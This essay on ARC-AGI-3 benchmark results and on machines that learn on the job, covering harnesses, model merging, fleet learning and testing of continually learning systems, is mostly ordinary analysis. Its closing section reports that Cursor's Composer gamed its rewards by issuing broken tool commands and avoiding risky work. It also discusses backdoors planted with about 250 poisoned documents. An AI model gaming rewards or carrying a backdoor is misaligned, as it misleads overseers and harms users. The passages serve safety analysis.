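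The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. But people finished only 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%, and in 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players reached the end.

### Counting moves

A model's score on a level depends on how many moves it took compared with people:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the model's number of moves and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. If h is 20 and the model takes 40 moves, it scores (20/40)², or 25%. If it takes 200, it scores 1%. In practice the foundation stops a model at five times the human number to save money, so a model that needed 200 moves would get nothing.

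The formula as printed would allow a score of 1.15², or 132%, on a level completed very efficiently, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both limit it to 115%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, a model that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score 1/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or about 5%.

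momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, compares the claim that people score 100% to p-hacking, which means choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. One complaint is that the formula punishes anything below the human standard and hardly rewards anything above it. That is fair. The squaring makes a model that is half as efficient as people look a quarter as good, and people who fail a level don't affect the standard for it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. None of this explains away the first results, though, because the best model in March scored 0.5%.

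### Three ways to misread a game

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and identifies three common mistakes.

The most common failure was to notice what a key did without working out what it was for. In the paint game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another key pour or dip paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

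Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks, and wasted moves testing ideas from Breakout. The models were slow to drop such expectations, which people also bring to new games.

The third mistake was to win a level for the wrong reason. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. That level could be won despite the error. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

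The two models went wrong in different ways that could not be seen from the raw scores. Opus tended to settle on a false theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often described the right idea but kept considering others and never made a plan.

### A player that forgot its own thoughts

Scores rose quickly from July. The table gives results on private games. The standard harness is the same for every model, and the adapted one uses memory-management features that a model's developer provides.

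| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2's score as 97.7% without naming the harness. This was presumably the adapted harness, since the standard score is lower.

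GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% had puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game again each turn.

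It was also losing earlier moves, because the harness deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 grids, fewer than the 50 moves a person can take on a single late level.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it got too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text and spent less time reasoning before each move.

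The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports standard scores from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and scores from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted harness. The 96.7% came from runs with reasoning set to "none", which suggests that keeping private reasoning is only part of the explanation. A model with that setting may reason in its visible replies, and a better record of the game would help it either way.

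ARC Prize defended its harness by arguing that a uniform setup without special settings makes comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to win using only the notes it chooses to keep. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The proper comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%.

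That is right for comparing models, but the adapted score is more informative for comparing a model with people, because the people tested in San Francisco could also remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. The adapted harness contains no advice about the games.

Other harnesses are harder to judge. The foundation had seen one, built by researchers at Duke University, raise Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but leave it at 0% on another. Its builders had worked with a few public games, and what helped on those did not always help on others. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 finished every level with the company's harness. If that result holds on private games, Opus 5, released in July, already had most of the ability that Astra showed in September.

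### Writing down the rules

With the adapted harness and the most reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so the comparison is with the more successful players. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more moves than people even after they could finish the games.

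Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It recorded where the objects were, what each control did and what Astra still had to do, in a shorthand it made up for the game. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two moving parts. Another note records the turn, the player's position, which way the player is facing and that the player is carrying nothing. The notes replace a grid of 4,096 cells with a few dozen characters, which are easier to reason about.

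The notes are visible because the standard harness keeps only what the model writes down. OpenAI's adapted harness instead carries over the model's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, so the best runs may have worked differently.

Some researchers ask for the rules as a computer program. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, or *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) to give its date, describes such a program as the agent's current hypothesis about the game. An agent of this kind can work as follows:

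1. It tries a key and records the grid before and after.
2. It writes a rule that accounts for the change.
3. It runs every earlier move through the program and repairs any rule that predicts the wrong result.
4. It searches inside the program for moves that lead to the goal.
5. It plays those moves in the real game and goes back to the rules if the grid does something unexpected.

Astra built much the same thing when given a tool for running code. In a maze game, it wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for fighting guards and another for predicting patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened.

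Step 4 saves many of the moves. In *Schema* (2026), an agent reached one level with rules that correctly predicted all 252 moves in its checks. It took 233 moves when it worked out its routes by hand and 65 when it used a planner. Both versions had learned the rules, so a low move count partly measures planning.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that the check in step 3 is limited because there is usually no complete test of whether a program for an unfamiliar game is right. A rule can fit every move so far and fail on the next. Opus 4.7's theory of teleporting, for example, would have passed the check until the second level.

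### How much this resembles human learning

To the extent that the number of moves captures Chollet's measure, the best machines now learn these games as efficiently as people who are good at them. They do so without bodies and without changing their weights. A child's way of learning is evidently not the only way to learn how a small new world works from little experience.

People may not have been trying to save moves, however. They earned $5 for finishing a game no matter how many keys they pressed, and pressing a key to see what happens is quick. Some did restart levels to finish them more efficiently. But a person who pressed a key ten times may have understood what it did after two, so the human move counts probably overstate how much experience people needed.

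Machines can also compute for any length of time between moves. *Memento 3* (2026) explains that building a model of the game, running it and replaying earlier moves do not add to the count. A program can test thousands of sequences before making a move, while a person can picture only a few. Chollet's definition allows this because it counts experience and not computation. This approach suits work where each attempt is expensive and there is plenty of time to compute, such as choosing the next experiment in a laboratory. It is less useful when a robot has to act quickly, for example to catch a falling plate.

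In September, paying a person to play a new game was still cheaper than using a model. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Comparing that figure with Astra's cost exaggerates the gap, because a company's price for using a model covers much more than electricity. Prices for a given level of skill also tend to fall.

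Preparation is a more serious worry. A model trained on thousands of similar invented games would start with a larger P in Chollet's formula, so its low E would mean less. The foundation's own competition shows how much specialised preparation can achieve. Entrants build systems for these particular games, and the winner, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56% without internet access. ARC Prize does not say in its account of Astra whether OpenAI trained it on similar games.

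*Schema* reports that, as of September, models whose training data ended before the games came out had scored no more than about 30% with the standard harness. Later models may have learned from the public games or from what people wrote about them, but they are also better models in general, so the timing doesn't show which explains their higher scores. The private games offer some protection, because they differ from the public ones and the foundation tried to make each unlike the rest. They offer less protection against a model that has practised exploring thousands of small coloured worlds, though an adult who grew up with video games has had some of that practice too.

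Models that solve a puzzle also can't always use its rule flexibly. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five models to use the rules of the original grid puzzles in other ways. The models had to write each rule as a program, pick out examples that broke it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer. Their success rates were 25 to 52 percentage points lower when they had to pass all five tests than when they only had to solve the puzzle.

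Some of that drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests. A solver that passed each test 87% of the time, independently, would pass all five only about half the time. Beger and colleagues also mostly limited how much the models could reason, and did not give the five tests to people. But the models often contradicted rules they had themselves written correctly, which someone who understood the rule would seldom do. The models date from early 2026, so Astra may not have the same weakness. Researchers could run a similar test with the games by asking a player who has just won to design a new level, or to explain why another player's plan will fail.

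The games are also far simpler to perceive than a room. Each cell takes one of 16 colours, which needs four bits, so a whole grid holds 2,048 bytes. By LeCun's figure, the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second, equivalent to nearly 10,000 such grids. The model receives the grid as text, with every cell exact, and never has to work out where an object ends or whether a shadow is a hole. Success at these games therefore does little to resolve the doubts that physics videos raised about what machines learn by watching.

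The rules never vary, either. If a key turns the bucket once, it will do so again in the same situation, so a player can learn what the key does from one press. One attempt teaches much less about a customer, who may say yes on Monday and no on Tuesday. ARC Prize cites the fixed rules and goals as a reason not to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and these games test a small part of those skills.

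Astra also loses what it learned when a game ends, unless the harness saves it. The people in the study played about nine games in a session, and some probably got better at starting a new one, for instance by learning to test every key before forming a theory. A habit of exploring well would help in every game, but it is harder to put into a note than the fact that a certain key turns the bucket, which would be useless in the next game.

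## What human-like learning would add to a machine that can be copied

Robots that run the same model can already share what they learn from practice. If a machine learned as well as a person, its copies might share what they learn in any job.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that superintelligence would be a kind of learner (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He pointed out that a human isn't an AGI if AGI means a system that can already do every job. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they learn as they go. Sutskever's superintelligence would be like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to start. Its makers would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn each job partly by trial and error.

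Patel replied that such a system could become superintelligent even if nobody improved its learning method. Copies of one model could each learn a different job and then combine what they had learned into a single model that would be able to do every job in the economy. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" (*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*).

Both pictures assume a learner that did not exist in 2025. Sutskever said in the same interview that models generalised far worse than people and that nobody yet knew how to fix it. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and expected a student who did well after 100 hours to have the better career. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The best models learned simple new games in about as few moves as people. In July, Epoch AI saw very little sign that models improved at a board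 game with practice, but by October newer models did improve.

### A thousand copies at work

Suppose a company sends 1,000 copies of a model to work in 1,000 accountants' offices for one 40-hour week. Together they gather 40,000 hours of experience. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so this is about 20 working years. If the copies worked day and night, they would gather about 84 working years of experience in the same week.

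This experience would differ from a 20-year career because having more copies would bring rare problems sooner but wouldn't make slow processes any faster. If a tax problem comes up once in every 10,000 hours of work, one accountant would see it about every five years, while the copies would see it about four times in their first week. But a dispute with the tax office that takes two years to settle would still be open in every office at the end of that week.

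Patel expects each new copy to add less than the one before, perhaps according to a power law. A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that in AI research even the billionth copy might find something important that all the others had missed. This is plausible for research, which keeps producing new problems, but less so for bookkeeping.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that machines can share lessons in a way people can't, because what a brain knows depends on the peculiarities of that brain. The knowledge dies with the brain, and a person can pass it on only by getting someone else to imitate the results, which is slow. A digital network's weights work equally well on any suitable computer, so thousands of identical copies can study different data and share what they learn by averaging the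 changes to their weights. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton said in 2025 that this makes digital networks millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

Counting bits supports the figure. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speech carries about 39 bits a second across a wide range of languages. A model with 5 billion weights of 16 bits each, about the size of the robot model π0.7, holds 80 billion bits. Speaking them at that rate would take 65 years, while a network connection of 10 billion bits a second could send them in eight seconds. But few of those bits would be new lessons. A listener who already knows how to fold shirts can learn a new way from "fold it with the collar facing up", which takes two seconds to say.

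### What it takes to combine lessons

Developers already use the simplest form of Hinton's idea to train large models. Many processors hold the same weights, and each calculates how to change them to improve results on its own share of the examples. The processors average these changes, apply the result, and repeat. The average is the same change that one processor would have calculated from all the examples together.

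This works because the copies never drift apart. Copies that learned in different offices would drift, and the developer would have to combine them afterwards. This is called model merging, and its basic formula is

w_merged = w₀ + λ Σ (wᵢ − w₀)

where w₀ is the shared starting weights, wᵢ the weights of copy i after its time at work, and λ a number that scales the total change. With n copies, setting λ to 1/n gives the average, and setting it to 1 adds up all the changes.

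Suppose a lesson requires one weight to rise by 2. If only one of 1,000 copies learns the lesson, averaging the copies' changes raises the weight by just 0.002, and the lesson is almost lost. Adding the changes keeps the full 2, but if every copy has learned the same lesson, it raises the weight by 2,000. More elaborate methods discard changes that are small or that go against the majority, so they may also discard a rare lesson.

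For merging to work well, several things must hold:

- The copies must start from the same weights. A tiny network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same answers as one that multiplies by −2 and then by −3. Averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged network always answers zero.
- They must not have changed too much, because a mixture of two very different networks may do neither job.
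- Their lessons must be compatible. If one client wants short emails and another wants long ones, the merged model has to remember which client is which, or it may write medium-length emails that annoy both.
- Someone must be able to tell good lessons from bad ones, since merging spreads both.
- The employers must allow it. A law firm may not want a rival's copy to learn from its cases.

The evidence on merging separately trained models is mixed. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to 12 publicly available versions of each of four language models. Different people had trained these versions for different purposes. Of the six merging methods tested, only the simplest, which adds up each version's changes to the original model, reliably beat the original, usually by less than 1%. Nobody had trained these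 versions to be merged, so a company that controlled all its copies might do better.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, had that control. They trained nine specialists from the same starting point, in subjects such as algebra, biology and programming, and tested 10,866 merged models. The average error after merging k specialists followed

L = L∞ + A/(k + b)

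where L∞ is the error that remains however many specialists are merged, and A and b are fitted constants. If b is 0, merging five specialists removes 80% of the error above L∞ that a single specialist has, and merging nine removes 89%. Larger models were easier to merge, and the results came close to those of training one model on all the subjects together. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, and they never merged more than nine specialists. If the formula held for 1,000 copies, nearly all of the benefit would come from the first few dozen.

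Copies may also become harder to merge as they gain experience. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared image classifiers trained for 256 steps with others trained for 2,048. The longer training raised the classifiers' average accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0%, but lowered the merged model's accuracy by about three points with several common merging methods. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found that the effect of longer training depends on the merging method. Simple averaging worked much worse when specialists had trained for too long, while methods that discard many of the changes worked best with specialists trained well past the usual stopping point. A company that wanted to merge its copies once a year would need to know which case applied.

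### Pooling the records instead

A developer can avoid merging by collecting records of what the copies did and training one model on all the records. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that learned this way. People first trained the shared model with demonstrations and corrections, and the robots then worked on their own. For each failed attempt, the software took up to three seconds of video and joint positions from shortly before the failure, searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trained the model more heavily on what the successful robots had done next.

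On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% (from 25 failures in 120 attempts to two) on robots that had supplied none of the training data. Larger fleets generally did better when each robot practised for the same length of time. People still had to judge each attempt and reset the scene, so larger fleets needed more human work. The result fits Hinton's remark, reported in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, that neural networks could learn much faster if they handled the physical world.

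Something similar has begun with software. Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its model Composer on how users respond to the model's work. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, then tests and releases the new model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this cycle can take as little as five hours. In a comparative test with real users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

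These gains are modest, and each version stays fixed until the next one replaces it. Still, Composer shows that a released model can keep learning in its weights from many users at once. Most companies leave this opportunity unused. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a leading laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and argues that this work does little to improve the model.

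Giving every user a separately trained copy would also be expensive. Patel explains in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a large set of weights runs efficiently only when it handles thousands of requests at once. He roughly estimates that one person with a private set of weights might pay more than 100 times as much for the same work. This cost favours large employers, small add-on modules, or a single model that learns from everyone.

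### Senses and speeds that people lack

A machine can learn from signals that people cannot sense. In 2018 Mingmin Zhao, Dina Katabi and colleagues at MIT trained a network to work out people's postures from reflected radio waves. During training, a camera filmed the same scenes, and a vision system estimated the postures that the network learned to match. Radio waves at these frequencies pass through walls, so the trained network could also follow people in the next room, where the camera could not see them.

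Machines can also find things in ordinary pictures that people miss. In the same year, Ryan Poplin, Lily Peng and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that such photographs revealed a person's sex.

People use instruments to detect heat, radio waves and magnetic fields, but they usually have to turn the readings into a picture or graph to interpret them. A network can take in raw readings from thousands of sensors together, though it still needs some way to learn what they mean. The MIT network learned from camera images that showed much what a person would see. Without such images, a network would have to use predictions or the results of its actions to find out whether a new sense was useful.

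Speed is the other difference. Genewein and colleagues note that a language model can take in several books in seconds, and that more computing power can make it think faster or explore more possibilities at once. Its owner can also pause it, for example during a long space flight, and restart it years later with its memory intact.

Fast communication may have a drawback, however. Genewein and colleagues describe the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people have to form compact ideas about the world and one another because they take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much they can process. A machine that can exchange everything in full has less need for such ideas, so it may never form them. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human ideas anyway, though this doesn't show that they would form equally good new ones.

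### What has to wait for the world

However fast a machine thinks, some of what it needs to know arrives at the world's pace. Suppose that a share p of the time it takes to learn something goes on waiting for results, and that a machine does everything else k times faster than a person. The total speed-up is

1/(p + (1 − p)/k)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors does little to speed up the parts of a program that have to run one after another. If p is 0.1, a project that takes a person 100 days includes 10 days of waiting and 90 days of work. A machine 1,000 times faster finishes the work in about two hours, but the project still takes just over 10 days.

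| Share spent waiting (p) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

When p is 0.1, going from 100 to 1,000 times faster makes little difference. Reducing the waiting helps much more, and a more capable machine can sometimes do that by choosing better experiments. If it needs half as many rounds of testing, the 10 days of waiting become five, and the total speed-up at 1,000 times faster rises from 9.9 to almost 20.

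Protein design shows both effects. Researchers often want a protein that binds to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. In 2022 Longxing Cao, David Baker and colleagues tested at least 15,000 designs for each target, and usually fewer than 1% worked. In 2023 Joseph Watson, Baker and colleagues designed proteins with a neural network called RFdiffusion, and 19% bound to their target. In 2025 Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues reported an average success rate of about 46% across a dozen targets with a method called BindCraft. With better design, researchers could test a few dozen proteins or fewer instead of tens of thousands.

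But researchers still had to test the designs, which meant ordering DNA for each one, putting it into cells, waiting for the cells to make the protein, purifying it and measuring whether it binds. This can take days or weeks. A laboratory can test many designs at once, but a thousand copies of the designer would not make the cells grow faster. Binding is also only the first step towards a medicine. Finding out whether a drug prevents a cancer from returning within five years may mean following patients for five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

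As machines produce ideas faster, checking them takes up more of the total time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that scientific agents raise for policymakers and funders. By one estimate, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues point out that training that many more people would take years, while a company with enough computers could start 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours. The artificial researchers would still have to wait for the factory to make their test chips.

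In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei listed five things that would limit a data centre full of AI systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He thought intelligence could get round some of these in time, for instance by inventing faster experiments. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to 10. That would be a tenfold speed-up, the limit in the formula when p is 0.1.

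This is a forecast, and p surely differs between understanding a protein and testing a treatment for ageing. A limit on speed also doesn't rule out the result. In an October 2026 interview with Mint, Demis Hassabis said he saw no "insurmountable obstacles" to curing cancer, only hard ones. A cure that took 10 years instead of 100 would still be an enormous achievement.

### How quickly people would put it to work

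Copies can learn from a job only if someone lets them do it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that adoption will be slow. They note that after a method is invented, someone has to build useful products with it, and people and organisations have to make changes before they benefit. Electric power took about 40 years to make American factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that slow adoption also slows learning, since people won't let a system practise freely on tasks where mistakes could kill someone.

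In the December 2025 essay, Patel dismissed talk of slow adoption as "cope for missing capabilities". Patel meant the ability to learn on the job. An AI with that ability would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all the company's documents in minutes and the company could copy one that did the job well.

That is a strong reply to the comparison with electricity. A factory had to be rebuilt around the electric motor, but a human-like learner could fit into an office as it is. The reply is weaker where the delay comes from outside the workplace. A hospital could not let a copy operate on patients just because it had learned quickly. Regulators, insurers and patients would all want evidence, some of which takes years to collect. Sutskever told Patel he expected very rapid growth once capable learners existed, but couldn't say how rapid, because the world is big and moves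 at its own speed. He thought countries with friendlier rules would grow faster.

If copies of a model learn mainly from work, the first company to get many of them into jobs will have the most experience to train on. That should improve its model and win it more jobs. Slow adoption would hold back this cycle, most of all in fields where practice is hardest to simulate.

### One learner or a society of them

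The discussion so far has treated the copies as parts of one learner that combines all its lessons. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single, titanic mind that absorbs all thought "almost certainly wrong". They compare the future of AI with earlier major transitions in evolution, such as the one in which single cells became specialised, cooperating parts of larger organisms.

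Genewein and colleagues allow for two possibilities. One is a huge collective of nearly identical copies that constantly share what they know. An AI chief executive in such a collective could in effect talk to every employee, so it would not need layers of managers. The other is a market of specialists that trade services, compete, and pass on results as people do.

The choice matters because merging makes copies more alike, and groups gain a lot from disagreement. Suppose five advisers each have an independent 60% chance of being right. A majority vote will be right 68% of the time, and with 101 such advisers, about 98%. If all 101 are copies with the same weights and evidence, they will tend to make the same mistake, and their vote may be hardly better than one opinion. Genewein and colleagues say it is still an open question how much a group of similar language models can gain from working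 together.

Patel expects AI systems to become more varied once they learn from experience, because those that do different work will learn different things. A developer might therefore want to share facts and skills widely while leaving some copies to develop their own judgement. A society of specialists would also be easier to build if merging continues to give small gains, since a tax specialist can ask a surgeon a question without having the surgeon's weights.

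Either arrangement could be an ASI, since ASI is defined only by what a system achieves. But whether a society of agents should count as one intelligence would matter to anyone trying to work out which part of it was responsible for a decision.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

Most safety tests happen before a model's release, which makes sense if the model then stays the same. Epoch AI points out that a system able to learn unfamiliar tasks would be harder to test for dangerous abilities, because it could acquire them after the tests. A model that can't plan a cyberattack in March might be able to by June, after three months of repairing companies' networks.

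Composer has already picked up bad habits from live use. Its training originally ignored any attempt in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both habits and changed the rewards. They argue that real users make such tricks easier to spot, since a model that avoids work soon annoys people. That argument is more reassuring about habits that show up in ordinary use than about those that appear only in rare situations.

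The pace of change also makes testing harder. At one version every five hours, a two-week safety evaluation would finish 67 versions too late. Cursor runs automatic tests before each release to catch serious declines in quality, but small ones could still add up. If a test allows each version to be 0.1 points worse than the last, 100 versions could lose 10 points in three weeks while passing every test. Comparing each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor would catch this decline, if the test measures the right thing.

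Pooling lessons adds the risk that one user could corrupt the model for everyone. Patel raises the possibility of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when it appears in a request. Having millions of honest users may not prevent this, because a large amount of good data is not a reliable defence. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of several sizes, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. Their backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and they planted it during pretraining, so it isn't certain that the same would work on a model that learns from its users.

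Competition could make this worse. Patel notes that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, such a delay would mean four months of lost learning, and companies would be under pressure to release their best models sooner, with less time for testing.

Patel proposes monthly or quarterly inspections in place of a single check before release, and concludes that governments should not lock in safety rules now. Regular inspections are sensible, although even monthly ones would miss a change that appeared and did harm within a week. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a law could require regular inspections as easily as a test before release. It could also require continuous monitoring and a new evaluation whenever a system's abilities changed by more than a set amount.

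Releasing AI gradually also has benefits. Sutskever told Patel that he had come to see this as more important, because people find it hard to imagine a powerful system until they see one. Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. This works for AI only if the early faults are small enough for people to survive.

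Copying also gives developers a safeguard that no employer of people has. They can save the weights every day, test a paused copy for as long as they like, and return to an earlier version if the system learns something harmful. But they have to notice the problem first, and restoring the weights does not undo what the system has already done. If the harmful lessons have spread to other companies' models or to notes outside the developers' control, the lessons would have to be found and removed there too.
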